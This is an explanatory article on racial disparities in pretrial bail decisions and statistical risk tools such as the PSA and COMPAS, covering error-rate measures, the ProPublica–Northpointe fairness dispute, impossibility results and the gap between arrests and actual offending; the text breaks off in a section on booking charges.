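# Racial disparities in human and algorithmic predictions of defendant risk, and how advice affects them

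## Bail decisions, risk scores and measures of error

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on a forecast of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest while free before trial. Many judges see a statistical risk score when they make that forecast. Judges and risk scores are both sometimes wrong, and their errors affect Black and white defendants unequally. Researchers have studied this disparity in court records, experiments with laypeople and field trials, and they disagree about which errors matter and how to measure them.

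The law limits what a court may do based on the forecast. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) describes the usual starting principle that a court cannot punish someone it has not yet found guilty, and that any restriction must serve a limited purpose, such as getting the person back to court or addressing a risk to public safety.

### From arrest to the release decision

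In a hypothetical case, police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest a 22-year-old man for felony theft. He has one prior misdemeanour conviction and a charge pending from another arrest, and he missed a court date last year. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the county's actual procedure in enough detail to follow his case through it.

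If he had been charged with a misdemeanour, he could have paid a sum set by a statewide schedule and left before seeing a judge. Because the charge is a felony, he has a first appearance, the hearing at which a court first considers release. A county rule calls for this hearing within 48 hours of the arrest. On the morning of the hearing, an assistant from the public defender's office tries to interview him in jail about his job, his family and how long he has lived in the county. A prosecutor assembles the charges, a sworn police account of the incident and a short criminal history. Court employees called assessors search state and national databases and compute his risk scores.

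In the afternoon the defendant enters a courtroom attached to the jail. A commissioner, the judicial officer who handles first appearances there, reads the charges and the police account on a screen. If the county supplies a printout of the risk scores, the commissioner reads that too. Both lawyers speak briefly, and the defendant usually does not speak to the court. Each hearing takes three to seven minutes, and the commissioner sees 20 to 40 people in a session.

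Other courts use even less. In four Utah counties, the judge makes the first decision without a hearing (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). The judge logs in to an online system, reads the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, may search the criminal record, and enters a decision. Neither side's lawyer takes part.

The Dane County commissioner chooses between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the defendant pays nothing to leave but may owe a stated sum if he misses court or breaks another condition. The county rarely tried to collect, so this worked much like release on a promise. With a cash bond, he must deposit the money before he can leave. Wisconsin law also allows detention with no option to pay, but the procedure is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues have no record of anyone attempting it. A commissioner who doesn't want near-automatic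 release therefore sets a cash amount, knowing that a high one may keep the person in jail until the case ends. Utah judges can order detention outright, which they call remand, and occasionally do.

Defendants given cash bail do not always stay in jail. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Analysis of Signature Bonds and Cash Bail* (2023), a review of 34,000 cases from 2017 to 2022, found that defendants given cash bail paid it 57% of the time. Wisconsin bans commercial bail bonds, but in many other states a defendant can pay a company to guarantee the sum. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, far more people paid a nonrefundable fee to a bail bond agent than posted the cash themselves, according to *The False Promise of Bail* (2025), a report by the advocacy group The Bail Project.

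Conversely, a defendant given a signature bond may stay in jail because of an immigration hold, or because the new arrest broke the terms of release in an older case. Imai and Shin's team therefore warn that "release" in their study means the judge's decision, "not necessarily what the defendant experiences". This distinction affects counts of errors, because a study that treats every cash bail order as a detention will count as detained many people who were free and could have missed a court date.

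The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2022) lists serious consequences for defendants who stay in jail, including a higher likelihood of conviction, loss of access to housing and damage to employment.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The scores on the commissioner's printout come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It is a risk tool: a formula or statistical model that turns facts about a defendant into a score for the risk of misconduct. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded it, and researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. (That organisation gives courts training and guidance on the tool.)

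The PSA has nine inputs: age, the current charge, and seven facts about the person's record. It does not use race, gender, jobs, housing or family. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), assessors must use only adult records, ignore offences that cannot lead to jail or prison, and disregard anything the defendant says in an interview. The inputs can still be related to race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools and judges, that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, and that youth adds points.

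Each input counts towards one or more of three totals. The points are from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The rows beginning "Either" and "Violent charge and" combine other inputs.

| Input | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Violent charge and age 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
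| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Either kind of prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

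The Dane County defendant gets 4 points for his risk of missing court: one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for last year's absence. He gets 7 for his risk of a new arrest: two for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the absence. Fixed tables convert those totals to scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest), giving him 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest. The violence total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which requires at least 4 points. He has 2, so he is not flagged.

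If the defendant were 23, his new-arrest total would drop to 5 and his score to 4. If the charge were assault instead of theft, neither score would change, because the current charge counts only towards the violence total. That total would rise to 4, which would trigger the violence flag.

People with high risk scores are still more likely than not to avoid misconduct. According to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, 94% of people with a new-arrest score of 1 are likely to stay arrest-free, compared with 74% of those with a score of 5 and 70% of those with a score of 6.

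Each jurisdiction writes its own table, known as a Decision Making Framework or a Release Conditions Matrix, to turn PSA scores into a recommendation about release or bail, since the PSA itself makes none. The City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix* would put the theft defendant at risk level 4 out of 5, and a violence flag would move him up to 5. Dane County's framework had four possible recommendations, from a signature bond up to cash bail above $2,500. In New Jersey, a score of 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary recommendation against release, according to New Jersey Courts, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* advises against ever including detention in such a table. Because these tables reflect local policy, two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different places. Judges need not follow the recommendation, and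 a decision that departs from it is called an override.

The PSA is now widely used. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in 24 others, including Los Angeles County and the counties around Chicago and Houston. Three of the listed counties started in 2026. Courts run hundreds of thousands of PSA assessments a year. Other tools are also in use. Petis (2026), in a briefing for Hawaii legislators, counted 23 other states that use some kind of pretrial risk assessment. A survey from around 2020, the Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, estimated that over 60% of the US population lived in a jurisdiction with a risk tool.

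In that survey, far fewer counties (11) used COMPAS, a commercial risk tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), before trial. Equivant publishes limited documentation of how the tool works. COMPAS is well known because its scores in Broward County, Florida, started the public dispute over racial differences in error rates.

### How to count errors

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a court releases 1,000 defendants after a tool has labelled each one high or low risk. A complete count of outcomes requires the court to release all of them, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed a court date (the problem of selective labels).

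| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Low risk | 120 | 560 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of the group with the predicted outcome: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people labelled high risk among those who would not commit misconduct, here 140 of 700, or 20%. The **false negative rate** is the share labelled low risk among those who would, here 120 of 300, or 40%. The same measures apply to a judge if "treated as high risk" replaces "labelled high risk". A false positive is then, for example, a person the judge detains who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble.

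The 20% false positive rate above is the share of people who committed no misconduct but had a high-risk label. It is easy to confuse with the share of people with a high-risk label who committed no misconduct, which is 44% (140 of 320).

A tool is **calibrated** across groups if people with the same score commit misconduct at the same rate, whatever their group. Here 56% of the high-risk people and 18% of the low-risk people commit misconduct, and calibration would require roughly those two rates in every group. Statisticians also call a tool calibrated if its forecasts match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten people with a 10% forecast commit misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that few validation studies report on this.

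Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the tool predicts. The tool classifies 740 of 1,000 people correctly, but a tool that labeled everyone low risk would classify 700 correctly.

All these figures except the base rate depend on where someone sets the threshold between low and high risk. Lowering the threshold means labeling more of the people who will commit misconduct as high risk, but also more of those who will not. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so statistics alone cannot determine it.

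The **AUC** (area under the curve) covers every threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who commits misconduct has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC for the table is 0.70, which is realistic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Tools in that range do better than chance but still rank many pairs in the wrong order. An AUC for all defendants together also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

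### The tool, the person, and the person with the tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public argument often runs together:

- **The tool alone:** how well does the score predict misconduct, and for whom does it fail?
- **The person alone:** how well do judges or laypeople predict without a score, and how do their errors compare with the tool's?
- **The person with the tool:** what does a judge decide after seeing the score, compared with what the same judge would have decided without it?

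Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A tool can predict better than judges and still not change their decisions if they ignore it. Judges can also give some parts of its advice more weight than others. The commissioner who heard most Dane County first appearances told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the missed-court score and the absences behind it, then at whether another case was pending, then at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and was sceptical of the local recommendation. Any racial gap in his decisions could therefore differ from the gaps in the scores and in the recommendations.

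A bail decision also requires more than a prediction. By the Boone County figures, about one in four people with a new-arrest score of 5 will be arrested again. Whether that justifies jail depends on how one weighs preventing one arrest against detaining three people who would not have been arrested. Wisconsin commissioners may consider many factors in choosing a bond, but they may set cash bail only as high as necessary to bring the defendant back to court, so a high new-arrest score is no legal reason to raise it. A risk score also estimates what happens if the court does not intervene. Imai and Shin's team stress that this leaves open whether intervening would help, because some people would not be arrested with or without cash bail, some would be arrested either way, and for some cash bail might make an arrest more likely.

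A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, such as the release gap, which is the difference between the shares of white and Black defendants released. Discrimination concerns how a difference came about. In its plainest form, an official treats a Black defendant worse than a white defendant whose case is otherwise the same. The Dane County Community Justice Council found a significant disparity between Black and white defendants in who gets a signature bond. The bond figures alone are not enough to establish or rule out discrimination, because charges and records may differ between the groups, and unequal policing may have shaped those charges and records. Discrimination is also possible when release rates are equal. If Black defendants in some court were on average less likely to commit misconduct than white defendants, and the judge released both groups at the same rate, the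 judge would be holding Black defendants to a stricter standard even though the release gap was zero.

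## Why error rates differ by race under the same score

The dispute over COMPAS began on 23 May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). *Machine Bias* counted the tool's errors across Broward County, Florida, and reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Two petty theft arrests illustrated the errors. A Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10, but she faced no new charges over the next two years, which made her a false positive. A white 41-year-old who had served prison time for armed robbery had shoplifted some tools. He was a false negative, because COMPAS gave him a 3 and he later broke into a warehouse.

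### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched those people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 matches. They calculated the algorithm's error rates for the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up.

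The outcome was a new arrest within two years. This included arrests for misdemeanours but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. Researchers usually call this outcome recidivism or reoffending, although it counts arrests rather than offences. It also differs from pretrial misconduct, because two years can run well past the end of a case and missed court dates don't count.

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe, the tool's developer, wrote in its guide that they interest supervision agencies more than low scores do. The counts below are ProPublica's, and the last three rows are calculated from them.

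| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
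| New arrest among people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica also compared defendants with similar criminal histories, ages, genders and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

### The replies

Northpointe disputed the analysis. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) summarises its reply, which was that false positive and false negative rates are flawed measures of fairness and that the right test is whether a label is correct equally often for each group. That test mainly compares **precision**, also called positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled high risk who go on to reoffend. COMPAS roughly passes, with precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

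A second reply came from three researchers who said they were not advocating for COMPAS. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's own data. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, so the scores ranked people about equally well within each group. Rearrest rates at each risk level were also fairly close:

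| COMPAS level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They then predicted rearrest from age, gender and COMPAS score, and found that adding race did not significantly improve the prediction. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

Black and white defendants' rearrest rates matched less closely for violent crime. Among people rated high on the violence scale, 38% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, though race again had no significant effect in the regression. If the difference is real, the violence labels understated Black defendants' risk of rearrest relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of what most readers took from ProPublica's article.

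Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high risk levels. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating, so the choice of cut-off did not create the gap. Another objection was that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation, not for people awaiting trial. This fairly limits what the study can show about COMPAS in general, but it is a weaker defence of COMPAS in Broward County, which did give that scale to people awaiting trial.

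### How both findings can be true

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided 805 by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest and got 45%. Northpointe's measure divides 805 by the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, which gives 37%. COMPAS made the same mistake for 349 white defendants, who were 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of those with a medium or high score, so only ProPublica's calculation gives Black defendants the higher error rate.

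Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained this difference in error rates with an identity that holds for any tool and any group of people. It relates the base rate (p), the precision (PPV), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high risk, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct high-risk labels. Correct labels are a share PPV of all high-risk labels, so for every correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives: pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves:

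FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must be larger too. Here is a hypothetical example with a precision of 2/3 and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
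| People | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffenders | 300 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 180 | 120 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 270 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 90 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 300 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 15% |

The identity gives the same answers: 1 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.30 for Group A, and 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.15 for Group B. In both groups, the tool produces one false positive for every two reoffenders it catches. Group A has more reoffenders to catch, so it has more false positives. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, which raises its false positive rate further.

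This tool is not calibrated, however. Of the people it labels low risk, 120 of 330 in Group A (36%) reoffend, but only 80 of 420 in Group B (19%). Suppose a different tool were calibrated, so that in both groups two in three high-risk people and one in four low-risk people reoffended. To match the number of people who reoffend in each group, it would have to label 360 people high risk in Group A and only 120 in Group B. Its false positive rates would then be 40% and 10%, and its false negative rates 20% and 60%. The calibrated tool has a wider gap in false positives than the first tool, and it adds a gap in false negatives. COMPAS shows a milder version of the same pattern.

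In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, and the identity also splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85.

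### The impossibility result

Chouldechova's identity is about labels, which require a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, treated as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, the scores match the observed rates of reoffending.
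- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Each seems like a reasonable requirement for a fair score. The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If one group's base rate is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, x must equal both 1 − y and half of 1 − y. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every reoffender gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero.

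If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. A court could then meet all three conditions even by giving every defendant the same score, although that score would be useless for deciding whom to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. In Broward County the base rates were 51% and 39%, and an AUC of about 0.7 is far from perfect prediction. The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated each defendant's risk without a tool would face the same conflict.

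### Why leaving race out does not equalise errors

COMPAS does not use race as an input (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*). Leaving race out does not guarantee equal error rates across races, though many people expect it to. Chouldechova's identity holds whatever the inputs are, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for scores that have no access to a person's group.

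A race-blind formula still uses facts, such as age in the PSA, that are distributed differently across racial groups. Two people with identical records and ages get identical scores, but the distribution of scores still differs between groups.

Chouldechova estimated how much of the COMPAS gap such facts explain. Among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, gender, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.72. The gap also remained when she compared only people with similar numbers of prior offences, so longer criminal records don't fully explain it. These results don't show that COMPAS used other factors as proxies for race, because the tool draws on more than 100 factors and she adjusted for four.

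Leaving out a group trait can even make a score less fair. COMPAS as used in Broward County ignored gender, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treated every 7 alike would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. But Flores and colleagues found that adding race to the COMPAS score hardly changed the prediction of rearrest, so a version that used race would probably have produced similar scores and a similar gap in error rates.

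### The threshold and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants does not reliably show that they face a stricter standard. Suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 50% chance of reoffending, and that the calibrated tool in the hypothetical example above estimates each person's risk correctly. In both groups, the court detains everyone with a two-in-three chance and releases everyone with a one-in-four chance. The groups face the same standard, but their false positive rates are 40% and 10%.

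How a court treats people near the threshold, or at the margin, shows whether it applies the same standard to every group. A false positive rate averages over everyone who does not reoffend, including people whose risk is far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on the threshold. Economists call this the problem of **infra-marginality**. A high false positive rate alone doesn't show whether the court set a lower threshold for a group, which would be discrimination, or whether more of the group's members are above a common threshold.

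False positive rates can differ between groups that reoffend at the same rate if risk is easier to predict in one group than in the other. For example, suppose two groups of 600 people each include 200 who would reoffend. In the first group, the available information puts everyone's risk at one in three. In the second, it separates 300 people with no risk from 300 with a two-in-three risk. A court that detains people whose risk is above 50% detains nobody in the first group, so the false positive rate there is zero. In the second group, where the predictions are better, it detains 300 people, including 100 of the 400 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 25%.

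Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to build a model of violent rearrest, for which the base rates were 21% among Black defendants and 12% among white defendants. With a single detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The AUC was also slightly higher for them (0.76 against 0.75), so worse information about Black defendants did not explain the gap. The researchers then made the Black defendants' scores less informative by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. At that point, the Black defendants the rule still detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

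A harmful policy can also lower the false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people, and that courts release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. Suppose 300 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 90 of them. If the crackdown adds 100 more defendants who would not reoffend and the court releases them all, the false positive rate drops from 30% to 22.5%, even though the court still detains the same 90 people and 100 more have been arrested.

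This argument weakens ProPublica's inference but does not show that COMPAS is fair, because a calibrated score can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges loan applicants only by postcode. The bank's scores are calibrated if Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate. But because it ignores income and credit history, the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. A bail tool that leaves out useful information could unintentionally do similar harm. The defence of a single threshold also assumes that the scores reflect real risk, which they may not if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct.

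### Why unequal false positives may still matter

Chouldechova agrees that the gap in error rates follows from the arithmetic, but she does not think that makes it harmless. Suppose a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, T_max, and a low-risk label a lighter one, T_min. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is:

(T_max − T_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

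If a medium or high COMPAS score meant 30 days in jail and a low score meant immediate release, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than their white counterparts. Those extra days would result from wrong forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly describe the complaint that people who do not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than non-reoffenders in another group.

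Judges at bail hearings don't know who will reoffend, so they can treat defendants with equal risks equally, but not all those who would not reoffend. That is a good reason not to blame judges for the gap in error rates, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap when choosing a policy. A legislature can care about who is harmed by mistakes even if no one can identify the mistakes in advance. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves note that differences in reoffending are partly a product of past discrimination. They also say that a single threshold is the best rule only if errors do the same harm regardless of whom they affect. If detaining Black defendants did more social harm, for example, a different threshold for them could be justified.

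So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Calibration helps show whether a score means the same thing for each group, while false positive rates show who bears the burden of its mistakes. That burden also depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova limits her argument to cases in which a high score brings a penalty, and notes that some agencies instead use scores to direct help to people. If a high score led only to a text message about the next court date, a false positive would do the defendant very little harm. Her formula implies that a court can reduce the harm by making the consequences of a high score milder, without changing the scores.

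Directly changing the error rates involves trade-offs. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision for both groups and its false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants, its false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to about 70%. Another option is to use different cut-offs by race, such as detaining white defendants with scores above 4 and Black defendants only with scores above 6. This gives up the single standard and reduces public safety.

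### What later validation studies found

The Broward County COMPAS data cover one tool in one place, and Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that data sets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. For *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), researchers built a risk tool from New York City records purely for study. Its overall accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic groups, but it was more likely to misclassify Black defendants as high risk than white or Hispanic defendants.

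The broadest evidence comes from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), the systematic review behind the AUC range given earlier. It covered 11 studies published or circulated by the end of 2018. Where the studies allowed a comparison by race, the tools generally predicted about equally well for each group. In three comparisons, they predicted notably worse for defendants of colour, though still at a level the reviewers rated fair to good.

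This evidence, which is sometimes used to answer ProPublica, does so only in part. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, write that studies of other tools do not consistently replicate ProPublica's results, and that some find the opposite, with better prediction for people of colour. But ProPublica found a difference in the kind of error COMPAS made for Black and white defendants, not in how well it predicted overall. Its own measure of ranking accuracy was 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. A tool can have the same AUC for both groups and still have very different false positive rates, so a study that reports only AUCs can neither confirm nor refute ProPublica's finding.

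The PSA is now the more important tool for pretrial release. *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, by DeMichele, Silver and colleagues, reports that an earlier study in Kentucky found the PSA's new-arrest and violence scales equally predictive and calibrated for Black and white defendants. The same study found that the missed-court scale predicted significantly better for white defendants. This could matter in a place like Dane County, where the main commissioner looked at the missed-court score first.

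Their own study covered 26,336 people in three counties, two in the Northwest and one in the Southeast. They calculated PSA scores from 2017 and 2018 records, before the counties had adopted the tool, so the scores could not have influenced the judges' decisions or, through them, the outcomes. The researchers compared Black, white and Hispanic men and women, although only one county recorded Hispanic ethnicity. They concluded that the PSA was a valid and consistent predictor of missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests across the six groups.

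More recent work has not filled the main gaps. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing tools have meaningful predictive power, but that validation studies differ widely in design and reported measures. They add that researchers often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about. The three-county PSA study, for example, could include only people who left jail before their cases ended, and counted new crimes only when they led to an arrest.

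## What arrest and court records leave out

Nearly all research on bail decisions counts arrests instead of offences, although police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest the wrong person. It also lacks outcomes for detained defendants. Either problem can make a judge or a tool look more or less fair than it is.

### Arrests and offences

Suppose that a court releases 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and that 300 in each group commit a new offence. If police arrest 60% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the white reoffenders, the recorded reoffending rates will be 18% and 12%. A tool built from these records would treat traits that are more common among Black defendants as signs of higher risk, even though the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

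A risk tool could pass a calibration test even if arrest records miss more offences in one group than in another. Suppose 60% of Black defendants who reoffend are rearrested, compared with 40% of white defendants who reoffend. If a score means an 18% chance of rearrest in both groups, then 30% of the Black defendants with that score reoffend, compared with 45% of the white defendants.

Arrests also lead to pending charges and convictions, which add points on the PSA. Unequal policing can therefore affect both the outcome a tool predicts and the information it uses to make the prediction.

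The evidence that police arrest Black offenders more often than white offenders is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs. Yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime a more reliable measure of offending than arrests for other crimes, because police have less discretion over whether to make them and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and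 one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Overall, police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

If the same pattern held for people on pretrial release, rearrests for robbery and assault would understate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants', the opposite of the pattern for drugs.

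Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

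Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where a larger share of offenders are Black. Police may try less hard to solve less serious violence against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Differences in how police agencies record crimes could also contribute. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the offender's race made little difference to the chance of arrest for assault, and the direction of that difference depended on which crimes and places they included.

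The study covers only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that counting only violent rearrests solves the problem. A tool trained on rearrests from both Tennessee cities would probably underestimate offending by the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

### What undetected offences could do to the COMPAS results

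Fogliato and colleagues (2020) calculated how undetected offences could change the COMPAS findings. For simplicity, they assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants. If police had missed reoffending by 12% of all white defendants, the two groups would have had the same true rate of reoffending, 51%.

In most of the scenarios the researchers considered, assuming equal base rates widened the gap in error rates, even though unequal base rates contribute to that gap. For example, suppose COMPAS had given medium or high scores to 52% of the undetected white reoffenders, the same share as for those with a new arrest. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for white defendants would then fall from 23% to 16%, because some of the apparent false positives were correct predictions. The rate for Black defendants would stay at 45%. Precision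 for white defendants would rise from 59% to 77%, compared with 63% for Black defendants, so COMPAS would no longer pass Northpointe's test either.

Nobody knows how many white reoffenders escaped arrest, so these figures show only what is possible. If just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended undetected, COMPAS would have failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

Offenses that don't lead to arrest can also make a fair tool look unfair. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a tool that researchers built appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk relative to Black offenders'. The tool could still have been calibrated for actual offending if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

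### Booking charges and missed court dates

A risk score can also depend on charges that prosecutors have not yet decided to file. When San Francisco police bring someone to jail, they choose the booking charges with almost no oversight. Prosecutors take about 48 hours to decide which charges to file, but the PSA report is due within 24, so it uses the charges the police chose.

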